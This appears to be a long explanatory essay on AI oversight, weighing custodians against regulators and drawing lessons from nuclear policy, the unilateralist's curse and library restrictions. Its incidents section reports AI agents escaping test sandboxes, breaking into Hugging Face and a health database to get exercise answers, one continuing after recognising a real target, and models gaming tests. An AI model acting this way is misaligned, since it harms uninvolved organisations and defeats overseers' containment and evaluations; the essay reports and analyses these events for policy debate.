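# Who should oversee powerful AI: what libraries, nuclear agencies, drug regulators and financial watchdogs can teach

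## What overseeing AI means and why it became urgent

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means deciding who may build, release and use AI systems, and on what conditions, then checking that they meet those conditions. In the United States, home to most of the leading developers, the companies still do most of this themselves. By December 2026, advocacy groups, researchers and some of the companies' own chief executives were asking Congress to step in (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). Lawmakers had draft proposals for federal safety standards, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch", but had not agreed on which should become law. In September, six chief executives had signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. In a poll the same month, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast.

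Many of the proposals are modeled on existing institutions. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) cites the American agencies for nuclear power, the environment and consumer finance as precedents for the agency he wants. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) includes among current ideas a private body like the one that supervises American stockbrokers. Nuclear inspectors watch reactors and fuel, and the brokers' supervisors watch firms and trades, but an AI overseer would have to watch something less familiar.

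### Models, weights and copies

That object is a model, a program that its developer trains instead of writing line by line. The developer runs it over enormous quantities of text, images and other data and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. When training ends, the weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy of the file and enough computing hardware can run the model.

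A frontier model is one of the most capable general models of its time. "General" means that the same system can write code, answer medical questions and plan a holiday. Its maker is called a frontier developer. Which models qualify changes as the technology advances, but lawmakers need a fixed threshold. California's 2025 law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later rounds of training by the developer. A machine doing a billion operations a second would need about three billion years to do that many. A developer can usually tell beforehand whether a model will cross such a threshold. But people worry about what a model can do, and the threshold measures only the computing used to train it. California's legislators acknowledged in the same text that models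 behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and they told a state department to review the definitions every year.

A model is unlike a reactor or a drug because it can be copied as a file. A reactor stays in one place, takes years to build and burns fuel that has to be mined and processed. A drug's formula may be public, but each pill still has to be made in a factory, and the manufacturer can recall a bad batch. A model's weights are both the formula and the product. A thief can copy them without removing the original, so the owner may not notice. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall these open-weight models after release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of such models and the rules that apply to them, adds that users can get round the built-in safeguards by training the model a little further or wording their requests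 cleverly. But a frontier model needs a lot of specialised hardware to run, so a stolen copy is of little use to someone with a laptop and more use to a government, company or criminal group that can rent a data centre.

### Gatekeepers, stewards, custodians and regulators

People in this debate often use four words for the overseer interchangeably, although they imply different powers. A gatekeeper is a person or body whose consent others need before they can get or use something. A nightclub doorman, for example, can turn you away and owes you no explanation. A steward looks after something on behalf of others and answers to them for it. The treasurer of a tennis club, for example, looks after the members' money and has to account for it at the annual meeting.

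A custodian is a steward who also holds a gatekeeper's power over something dangerous or valuable. For example, the technician with the key to a school's chemical store looks after the acids for the school, decides which teacher may take what, and answers to the head for her decisions. A regulator has legal authority to make or enforce rules for people who keep control of the thing themselves. A food inspector, for instance, can close a restaurant but doesn't hold the key to its kitchen or choose its menu.

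An AI custodian would control a model's weights, or at least rule on each request to use them, while an AI regulator would police the companies that control the weights. At present, each frontier developer is the gatekeeper of its own closed models. It is harder to call the developer a steward, because it answers mainly to its owners and other people bear part of the risk. Anthropic, one of the leading developers, held back a model in the spring of 2026. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) acknowledged that many saw the decision as responsible but objected that the public was still relying on the discretion of a few executives.

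### The jobs an overseer can do

Titles aside, an overseer's powers come down to some selection from these jobs:

- Control access, by deciding who may use the thing and for what. Pharmacists do this with prescription drugs.
- License people, so that only those who have shown their competence may do the work, and can lose the right to do it. Surgeons and airline pilots work on these terms.
- Approve products before release. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed on 30 November 2026 that independent testers examine new models and that the government have authority to block unsafe ones, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). When Hatheway wrote in May, the federal testing centre, CAISI, examined models only by voluntary agreement with their makers.
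- Inspect, which means going in to look while the work is under way. The same proposal would place independent evaluators inside the companies with "employee-like access".
- Set standards that developers must then meet, for instance on guarding weights or reporting accidents. California gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
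- Investigate after something has gone wrong, as air-crash investigators do.
- Order a halt. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart treat the episode as a patch, a law written for one purpose and pressed into service for another.

The jobs depend on one another. The power to block a model is of little use without a test that can find the danger, and nobody can order a halt to something they don't know about.

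### Why the question sharpened in 2026

Frontier models became good at breaking into computers. Most large programs contain flaws that their makers do not know about, and an intruder who finds one can write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to get in. Doing this well used to take scarce human skill. In June, Senator Mark Warner told a Senate committee that, according to the head of the National Security Agency, Anthropic's Mythos model had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. The remark was second-hand, and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who quotes it in Persuasion, notes that experts later added caveats. His argument does not depend on the remark being exact. He writes that advocates of regulation had never been able to say clearly which harm they wanted to prevent, and now they had one that frightened national-security officials.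 In August, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models could find and exploit weaknesses across multiple computer systems if safeguards were lacking, and that many other developers' models, including open ones, would soon match them.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on hard hacking exercises in sandboxes, isolated computers meant to have no route to the outside. The models worked as agents, carrying out a task step by step without a person directing each move. They got onto the internet, shared discoveries on a message board they had improvised, and between 11 and 13 July broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the exercises. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part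 on 21 July. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of those runs its models had entered the real systems of three organisations, in the earliest case in April. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed. In September it emerged that an OpenAI agent working on a research task had broken into a national health database in Australia, according to ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*.

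The two developers explain their cases differently. OpenAI calls its own a "warning shot" and attributes it partly to training that had rewarded the models for elaborate cheating. Anthropic considers its cases closer to an operational failure, because it had told the models they had no internet access when, through a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm, they did. That fairly describes how the models got out, but one of the three carried on after recognising that its target was real. The difference matters to an overseer because better-sealed test environments would solve much of Anthropic's problem but less of OpenAI's.

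Either way, the developers found out late. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a security incident on 5 July did not understand what that meant, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signals that the company missed or failed to act on. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, later investigated at OpenAI's request. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. The company's timeline dates the first message on the board to 12 May, eight weeks before that period began.

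California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the affair on 16 November. The complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The figure comes from the company's own reports to the state. It is not a count of confirmed attacks, and no court has ruled on the claims. A United Nations scientific panel uses "loss of control" for a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The figure alone does not show how many of the incidents were that serious. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit appears to single out one company for a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking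 Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He may well be right, but a challenge shared by every major laboratory would strengthen the case for outside oversight.

### Five questions for any comparison

An institution that works well for one dangerous thing can fail badly with another. Five questions help judge whether an oversight model from another field is likely to work for AI.

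1. Can anyone count the dangerous thing? Where inspectors can count, they can notice that some is missing. A stolen copy of a model's weights leaves no gap on the shelf, although the chips that run it are countable.
2. Can anyone measure its danger beforehand? Approval before release depends on this. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that testing had become harder, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test, so that a dangerous ability can escape notice. They also describe an "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may entrench rules that do not work, and governments that wait for proof may leave people exposed.
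3. How many hold it? An overseer can put a resident inspector in each of five companies. With five thousand holders it has to fall back on licences and spot checks. For AI the number can change quickly. In November 2025 an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so an ability that a handful of companies hold now may soon be on offer to anyone with the hardware.
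4. Can anyone undo a mistake? If a recall is possible, an overseer can afford to let some things through and correct them later. Publishing weights is a decision of the other kind.
5. Who bears the harm? People take care with things that are likely to hurt them. They are less reliable about harm to strangers, and Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's tests.

Dynamite is a convenient test case. Alfred Nobel patented it in 1867 as a way to make nitroglycerine safe to carry by soaking it into a porous earth. It comes in sticks, which a quarry can count each morning and night. A manufacturer can set off a few sticks to learn how the rest of the batch will behave. Old sticks leak nitroglycerine and become easier to set off, but chemists understand how this happens. Thousands of mines, quarries and demolition firms have good reason to hold some dynamite, so a single custodian would be impractical.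 Nobody can undo an explosion, though the police can sometimes recover stolen sticks before anyone lights them. An explosion may also harm workers and passers-by who had no say in how the owner stored the dynamite.

Those answers favour licensing many holders and tracking the dynamite closely, which is roughly what American federal law does. Anyone who makes or buys explosives needs a licence or permit and must keep them in locked stores, keep written records, and report any theft within 24 hours of discovering it. The recipe for dynamite has been public for a century and a half. That is tolerable because a person who knows the recipe still has to obtain the ingredients and do the dangerous work of mixing them, whereas someone who has a model's weights only needs computers to run it.

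## The argument for custodians, premise by premise

American law lets thousands of firms hold dynamite and keeps track of the sticks. People who want a custodian for AI think frontier models need stricter treatment, with one body in control of access. The reasoning is much older than AI. Plato applied it to government, and physicists and political scientists went over it again after 1945, when the dangerous things were reactors and bombs. It has five premises:

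1. The possible harm is vast and hard to undo.
2. Few people can judge it.
3. The builders have interests that distort their judgement.
4. It is possible to find a competent body that is loyal to the public.
5. That body's mistakes and abuses would cost less than having no custodian.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. The first three are complaints about the present arrangement, and much public argument about AI goes no further. The last two compare that arrangement with a body that does not exist yet, which makes them harder to defend.

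### A harm that nobody can take back

In his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, or beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom attributes the absence of black balls so far to luck.

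His main example starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. In the example, a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass would have been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. Others would have made the same discovery anyway, and no government could have collected all the glass.

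Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing highly illegal things, the world has no reliable way to solve problems that need every country's cooperation, and people's motives vary so much that a few would cause a catastrophe even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as 15% of the world's population dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade.

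He calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Even if it is true, AI may not be a black ball. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that it is. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that information about bioweapons is already widely available online, and that restricting dangerous materials and equipment works against terrorists whether or not they use AI. They also argue that automated tools for finding software flaws have tended to help defenders more than attackers.

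A custodian's supporters can concede some of this. Their argument requires only a harm that is large enough to matter and impossible to reverse, not the end of civilisation. Publishing a dangerous model's weights is certainly irreversible, but the size of the harm is much less certain. The break-ins of 2026 were alarming but far from devastating.

Bostrom's argument also supports custodians in fewer cases than it seems to, because custody works only when the dangerous ability depends on something scarce. If mass destruction took only glass and a battery, a custodian would have nothing to guard. For that case Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a collar of cameras and microphones. He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. His example of a case where custody could work is DNA synthesis. Instead of letting anybody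 buy a machine that makes DNA, a country could have a few closely monitored firms make it to order. The abilities of a frontier model that runs only on its developer's servers can be guarded in a similar way until an open-weight model matches them, perhaps a year later.

### Who is able to judge

In the *Republic*, from the fourth century BC, Plato compares a badly governed city to a ship whose sailors quarrel over the helm. None of them has studied navigation, and they call the one man who has studied it a useless stargazer. Plato would have the city ruled by a small class with long training, chosen from those he calls guardians. Rule by a few people whom others consider specially qualified is called guardianship, and people have proposed new versions of it ever since.

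Nuclear power gave the argument a modern form. Alvin Weinberg, who wrote *Salvaging the Atomic Age*, ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a main American centre of reactor research, from 1955 to 1973. He complained that unlikely accidents came to seem plausible once the public began discussing them, and that American reactors were carrying "safety system after safety system" as a result. Yet, according to The Scientist's *Scientists and Education*, he went out of his way to praise the country's open debate. He thought laypeople misjudged the danger, but did not conclude that they should stay out of the debate.

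The political scientist Robert Dahl argued against leaving nuclear weapons to experts, even though he had written in 1953 that the political processes of democracy "do not operate effectively with respect to atomic energy policy" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2016). In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture drawn from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship*, Dahl (1985) argues that guardians would need both technical and moral competence. In his view, few people have the technical competence, but nothing suggests that weapons experts have more moral competence than anybody else, and their training may even dull it.

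Dahl lists the decisions that nuclear policy involves: whether nuclear war could ever be right, whether threatening it is, when to use the weapons, what to aim at, and when to surrender. Physics can't settle any of these, and even whether a risk is acceptable depends partly on whether a person would rather seek the best outcome or avoid the worst. Technical language can also hide a moral choice. Strategists distinguished military targets from civilian ones, but when the West German defence ministry ran war games in 1962 with military targets only, the result was 10 to 15 million simulated deaths.

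The distinction also applies to AI. Suppose a new model is very good at finding flaws in software. Engineers can estimate how many hospitals would still be running unrepaired systems three months after its release, but they have no special authority to say how many hospitals it is acceptable to endanger for faster repairs everywhere else.

In *The democracy and substantive justice*, the philosopher Shaveko rejects Dahl's claim of equal moral competence. He argues that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably develop further than others. He is probably right that people differ, but there is no examination for moral judgement that satisfies almost everyone, as there is for engineering, so the rest of the public has no reason to accept the choice of custodians.

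Narayanan and Kapoor question whether anyone can judge the danger at all. Insurers can price the risk of car accidents from millions of past ones, and poker players can work out the odds from the deck. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model, and their estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to ban an AI model because it has, say, a 3% chance of causing disaster. It matters less for a custodian who asks a narrower question, such as whether the model can break into a well-defended network. Testers can check this directly, although models that recognise a test have made the results less reliable.

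### Builders with a stake in the answer

Marietje Schaake, a policy specialist at Stanford, imagines the head of JPMorgan telling Congress that finance is too complicated for lawmakers, so banks should write their own rules against money laundering. Congress would ridicule him. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who co-founded the teaching organisation fast.ai, quotes her with approval. But *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) goes on to argue against licensing AI developers at all, which makes him awkward to cite in support of custodians.

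A frontier developer gains money and prestige by releasing a model before its rivals, while strangers bear much of the harm if the release goes badly. This can affect decisions even when everyone is honest. An engineer who hopes a bad test result is a fluke will run the test again, but will accept a good result without retesting.

Developers have reasons to be careful. A disaster would bring lawsuits and drive away customers, and Anthropic gave up revenue when it held back a model in the spring of 2026. But such restraint lasts only as long as the company's leaders want it to.

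Self-interest can also lead builders to support a custodian. Howard was responding to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 white paper that proposed safety standards and possibly licences for frontier developers. He notes that many of its authors had connections to OpenAI and Google. Licences make it harder for newcomers to compete, so established companies may welcome them for reasons unrelated to safety. The premise about builders' interests is the best supported of the five, but it counts against letting builders design their own overseer as well as against leaving them without one.

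### When everyone means well

Even if every developer cared only about the public good, errors of judgement would still be a problem. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers situations in which any one of several people can do something that affects everybody. Each judges independently whether the act would do good. Some are too hopeful and some too gloomy, and the most hopeful one acts.

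Auctions have the same structure. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winning bidder may well have paid too much, because everyone else thought the item was worth less. A more concrete case is Australia, which had almost no wild rabbits in the mid-nineteenth century, though many people could have released some. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two to hunt, expecting little harm, and their descendants stripped large areas of farmland.

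Let *p* be the chance that one actor wrongly judges a harmful release to be good, and let *N* be the number of actors. If their errors are independent, the chance that all of them judge correctly is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one gets it wrong is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With six developers and a 5% chance of error each, that is 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26%. With 20 developers it is about 64%, even though each developer's chance of error is the same. Commercial pressure raises *p*. If it doubles each developer's chance of error to 10%, the figure for six rises to 47%.

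The curse is strongest where the harm is moderate. In the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, each actor's estimate is the true value plus a random error. If a release is harmful by an amount equal to the typical error (one standard deviation), a single actor will wrongly judge it beneficial about 16% of the time, and the chance that at least one of four does so is about half. If the release is three times as harmful, the chance that any of six actors makes this mistake is below 1%. The curse therefore matters little when everybody can see a disaster coming, but it does apply when sensible people disagree, as they have about most decisions to release AI models.

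A single custodian with the same 5% chance of error would reduce the risk from 26% to 5%. But it could also keep a beneficial model locked away by wrongly rejecting it. The public hardly faces that risk when six developers decide separately, because all six would have to make the same mistake. The table assumes that errors are independent and that the chance of error is 5% in each direction.

| Who decides | A harmful model gets out | A beneficial model stays locked away |
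|---|---|---|
| Six developers, any of whom can release it | 26% | 1 in 64 million |
| Six developers, any of whom can veto it | 1 in 64 million | 26% |
| One custodian | 5% | 5% |
| A panel of five, by majority vote | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A veto creates the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, because one member's mistake is enough to block a good action. Bostrom and colleagues give the United Nations Security Council as an example. The five-member panel does so well because it errs only when at least three members make the same mistake at once. On these figures, the best custodian is a committee whose members judge independently.

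Developers' errors are unlikely to be independent, however, because AI developers hire from the same universities, read the same research and run similar tests. Suppose that half of each developer's 5% error rate comes from a flaw in a shared test, which misleads either all of them or none. The chance that at least one of the six wrongly releases the model falls to about 17%. If all of the error is shared, the six always make the same decision, and the chance is 5%. A custodian relying on the same test would then do no better than the developers it replaced. With half the error shared, the panel's chance of releasing a harmful model rises from 0.1% to about 2.5%, because members cannot outvote a mistake they all make. A custodian therefore gains more from developing its own tests than from adding experts who trust the industry's tests.

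The number of decisions matters as much as the number of deciders. A custodian who faces 20 harmful requests, with a 5% chance of wrongly approving each, has a 64% chance of approving at least one. Having a separate custodian in each country brings back the original problem, because the most permissive country decides for the others. If two national custodians could each release a model to the world, and each had a 5% chance of wrongly doing so, the chance of a wrongful release would be about 10%.

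Actors can also avoid the curse without a custodian. Bostrom and colleagues propose that actors in this position should be more reluctant to act alone. In their model, an actor in a group of four should go ahead only if the benefit looks at least as large as the typical error. A group can also agree to wait. In 1974 American microbiologists suspended their experiments in combining DNA from different organisms until they had discussed the dangers, and in February 1975 they agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in California. But such restraint depends on good faith, which developers competing for customers may not have enough of.

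Bostrom and colleagues also raise a historical objection to their own argument. Daniel Ellsberg gave the press the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War, when most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. A rule of deferring to the majority would have stopped him. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses cases like this to build a general defence of acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the mavericks who turned out to be right and forget the others. They add that past societies may have discouraged independent action so heavily that some extra recklessness did good. Neither answer settles the matter, but Ellsberg's case does suggest that a custodian should have no power to silence its own staff.

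### Finding the guardians

Plato worried about his guardians' loyalty, so he proposed strict rules for them. They would own no private property beyond necessities, eat together like soldiers and never handle gold or silver. The future rulers among them would pass tests from childhood and reach the highest office only at about fifty. Modern conflict-of-interest rules are a milder version of the same idea. They restrain greed better than they restrain the love of power, which is the greater danger in someone who controls the world's most capable AI.

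Weinberg was more interested in whether such people would last. In "Social Institutions and Nuclear Energy", published in *Science* in 1972, he wrote that nuclear scientists had made a Faustian bargain with society. They offered almost unlimited energy and in return required "both a vigilance and a longevity of our social institutions" to which people were unaccustomed (quoted on the blog Nuclear Green, 2010). Radioactive waste remains dangerous for thousands of years, and Weinberg wanted skilled people always on hand to deal with unforeseen problems. He thought this was possible because what he called the "military priesthood" already did something similar in guarding nuclear weapons against accidental use. He described the same requirement two decades later in a sequel, which appeared in Japanese as Weinberg's *社会制度と原子力(その2)* (1996).

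The blog Nuclear Green argues that the bargain was avoidable, because Weinberg's own laboratory had developed a reactor fuelled by molten salt that could have made permanent guardians unnecessary. Whether or not the blog is right about reactors, it is worth asking of any proposed custodian whether engineers could instead make the thing being guarded less dangerous.

An AI custodian would probably have to work faster than the one Weinberg asked for, but wouldn't have to last as long. A model's skill at breaking into today's software becomes less useful as people fix the software, so its weights may need guarding for a few years at most. But the custodian would have to judge a new model every few months, and wouldn't have quiet decades to build up a tradition.

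Shaveko summarises and rejects two more of Dahl's arguments against guardians. The first is that no elite will go on serving the public unless the public controls it, and the second is that only the people can decide who belongs to the elite. Nuclear weapons give some support to the first argument. In *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons*, van Buuren recalls Richard Nixon boasting in 1974 that he could pick up a telephone and, 25 minutes later, millions of people would be dead. Weinberg's priesthood could prevent an accident, but it worked for a president who had sole legal authority to order a strike and whom nobody could overrule.

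Even an elected custodian would answer to too few people. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* argues that one country's control of nuclear weapons cannot be fully democratic, because people abroad would suffer from their use and have no say in it. The same is true of AI. When an OpenAI agent broke into a national health database in Australia, the patients had no vote in the country where the company is based.

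The best reply is that a custodian can have a narrower role than Plato's guardians, who decide everything, including what is good. A legislature could decide how much risk is acceptable and leave the custodian to judge whether a particular model exceeds it, under rules for appointing and dismissing the custodian's leaders. That answers much of Dahl's objection, but the custodian would still choose the tests, and choosing what to test for is partly a moral decision, as choosing "military" targets was. A competent and reasonably loyal technical body seems achievable, but the case for letting it set its own goals is much weaker.

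### What a custodian would cost

Howard begins his case against control by comparing a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen. Nobody can guarantee that its users will do no harm, so the only way to be sure is to keep the weights from the public and offer a restricted service. The people who have the full model then have an enormous advantage over everyone else, including the governments trying to supervise them. Rivals will try to steal it or bribe someone for a copy, and ambitious people will seek jobs on the body that controls access. A licensing board could become "the most powerful group in the world". Howard would instead regulate risky uses, such as those in medicine, and let open models spread so that defenders have them too.

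Howard wrote that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. That claim has been harder to defend since July 2026, when models that OpenAI was still testing broke into Hugging Face. He could reply that testing is a kind of use, but then rules about use would have to apply inside the developer's laboratory, which he wanted to avoid.

His warning about power has held up better. A few companies now control the strongest models, and they reached that position without any licensing law. A custodian might check their power or add to it. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, argues that the US government's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk showed that the state has far more leverage over these companies than people had realised. He also argues that AI makes mass surveillance easier. If the government were also the custodian, it would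 have even more leverage.

Bostrom shares the worry, warning that a world government would be a single point of failure and that a surveillance system built for emergencies would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism". As one remedy, he suggests that operating the system should require the consent of several independent parties. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) goes further and argues that no single entity, including the AI itself, should be in charge of AI. Splitting control makes abuse harder, but if each party can veto releases, it also leads to the result in the second row of the table, where six careful people withhold a quarter of the good models.

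That kind of loss is easy to overlook because nobody sees the benefits that never arrived. Encryption was nearly such a loss. The US government restricted its export, proposed a built-in means of government access to encrypted communications, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and officials later undid most of this, and encryption now protects online banking. Narayanan and Kapoor tell the story in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute.

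Their alternative is resilience, which means preparing society to absorb harm from any source. Governments would pay for security testing in schools and hospitals, screen orders for synthetic DNA and require companies to report accidents. In their original essay, they also favoured several regulators over one. Restricting access, by contrast, creates a single point of failure. If the weights leak or training becomes cheap, the restriction fails all at once, and a society that relied on it will be less prepared. If most software depends on one or two approved models, a flaw in either will spread to all of it, as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

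Critics of *AI as Normal Technology* have mostly attacked the word "normal". The journalist Derek Thompson accepts the paper's account of AI's slow effect on jobs but argues that AI's risks are abnormal, because it develops dangerous abilities that even its developers did not expect. He thinks this justifies extraordinary rules on what companies may sell. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, also thinks the paper is closer to right than wrong about jobs, but she thinks AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has.

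Narayanan and Kapoor answered Thompson by listing three marks of an extraordinary intervention: it acts on harms that are expected but not yet seen, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these marks a measure has, the stronger its justification must be. The export-control order that suspended access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 arguably had all three. A custodian created by Congress would not bypass normal lawmaking, and after the summer's break-ins it would be acting partly on harms that have already occurred.

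They also conceded that restricting access to advanced systems might be useful in the short run, and that governments have so far done little to build resilience. The second point is a real weakness in their case, because resilience needs Congress to find the money and agencies to cooperate, and they admit that the federal government is not known for either. An imperfect custodian may look poor next to a well-defended society, but society is not yet well defended, and some hospitals still run old software.

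The remaining dispute is mostly about how long a custodian should hold on to a model. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that openly available models trail the best closed ones by a few months at most. That is long enough for a custodian to give a dangerous model to the people who maintain important software, so that they can repair it before attackers have anything as good. Used this way, custody allows time to build resilience, and wrongly withholding a model does little harm because it comes out soon anyway. Anyone who wants to keep a dangerous ability out of circulation for good has to say whether they would also restrict open-weight models, a question Narayanan and Kapoor put to Thompson's side. Without such restrictions, the custodian's control ends when the open models catch up. To enforce them, the custodian would need authority over everyone able to train such a model, including people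 in other countries.

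## Libraries: how they keep, lend and restrict knowledge

Librarians have long known that locking up one copy of a work achieves little when other people have their own, and open-weight AI models pose the same problem. Libraries are unusual gatekeepers because most of their work is helping strangers find things. But they do restrict some of what they hold, and have done so long enough to show which restrictions work.

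### From the order list to the reading room

No library has room for everything, so staff first choose what to acquire according to a policy. A town library, for example, may buy six copies of a thriller and no textbooks on drainage. A cataloguer then records each book's author, title, edition and subject and gives it a place on the shelves. For letters and other unpublished papers, an archivist also records the provenance, meaning who created them and who has owned them since. Conservators protect the collection from damp, light and insects.

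Anyone can walk into most public libraries, but a research library may ask readers to register and explain what they need. Lending depends on knowing who has the book and when it is due, and on being able to buy another if it never comes back. Libraries therefore seldom lend what they can't replace. They restrict some items further to meet donors' conditions or protect the privacy of living people. *Library and Archives 101*, an essay published in March 2026 by Authors Alliance, a group that promotes access to knowledge, mentions that its writer has advised on collections so sensitive that letting anyone read them could put people in physical danger.

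Suppose a politician's widow gives his letters to a university. The deed of gift closes one folder, about a family illness, until 2040 and lets researchers read the rest under supervision. A historian finds the letters in the online guide and asks for Box 12. An archivist checks the deed, removes the closed folder and leaves a slip in its place, so the historian knows a folder is missing and when she can see it. She shows identification and leaves her coat, bag and pens in a locker. In the reading room she gets one folder at a time, while a staff member sits where he can see her hands. She takes notes in pencil. When she finishes, he checks the contents, signs the folder back in and returns the box to the store.

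The library has almost perfect control over the paper but hardly any over the information, since the historian leaves with everything she has read. That suits the library, which wants people to use the letters. But it can protect the closed folder only as far as the law allows. Boston College held interviews about the violence in Northern Ireland under embargo, and litigation forced it to release some of them. Authors Alliance also recalls a Michigan case in which an appeals court held that papers a university library had promised a donor to keep closed were public records and had to be opened.

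### Chains and locked cupboards

Medieval libraries chained their books to the shelves to prevent theft. A large Bible could take the skins of more than a hundred animals, so a stolen book was a serious loss. At Hereford Cathedral, which still has its chains, each one is just long enough for the book to reach the reading desk. The chains kept books available to the next reader by limiting where they could be read, and had little to do with restricting what people read.

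To control what Catholics read, Pope Paul IV issued an Index of Forbidden Books in 1559, and the Church kept one in force until 1966. Scholars could apply for a licence to read banned works, an early form of tiered access. In 1616 the Church suspended Copernicus's book on the motion of the earth pending corrections, which it published in 1620 for owners to make by hand. The historian Owen Gingerich later inspected hundreds of surviving copies and found that most owners in Italy had made the corrections, but hardly any elsewhere had. Thomas James, a Protestant and the first librarian of the Bodleian in Oxford, published a version of the Index in 1627 as a guide to what the library should acquire.

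National libraries later locked up erotica. From the mid-nineteenth century, the British Museum's library, now part of the British Library, kept such books in a collection called the Private Case. The French national library kept its own in the Enfer, or "Hell". The British Museum left the Private Case out of its public catalogue until the 1960s, so readers had to know a book was there before they could ask for it, and then had to persuade the staff that their reasons were serious.

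These cupboards kept the books away from casual readers, thieves and vandals. They also preserved works that the police would have burned and that historians now rely on. But they had almost no effect on the trade outside. Henry Spencer Ashbee, a Victorian businessman, bought thousands of erotic works and left them to the British Museum along with his fine collection of Cervantes. The trustees accepted both because they wanted the Cervantes. D. H. Lawrence had *Lady Chatterley's Lover* printed in Florence in 1928, and travellers smuggled copies into Britain for three decades. After a jury acquitted its British publisher in 1960, the book sold about 200,000 copies in a day.

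A lock therefore kept a text from the public only if the library held the sole copy or readers could not afford another. A closed AI model is roughly like a sole copy until an open model matches it. The missing catalogue entries are a separate warning, because readers couldn't challenge a restriction they didn't know about.

### Open shelves and private borrowers

In 1908 the president of the American Library Association, Arthur Bostwick, told its members, with approval, that the public increasingly looked to them as censors. By 1939 the association had largely changed its mind, and it adopted what became the Library Bill of Rights. The current version asks libraries to provide material on all points of view, to resist censorship, and not to deny anyone the use of a library because of origin, age, background or views. The association added an article on privacy in 2019.

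The Indian librarian S. R. Ranganathan had made a similar case in 1931, building on his first law of library science, "books are for use". According to Authors Alliance's summary, he argued that readers have to know in advance what they want if staff fetch every book from a closed store, while open shelves let them come across books they would never have thought to request.

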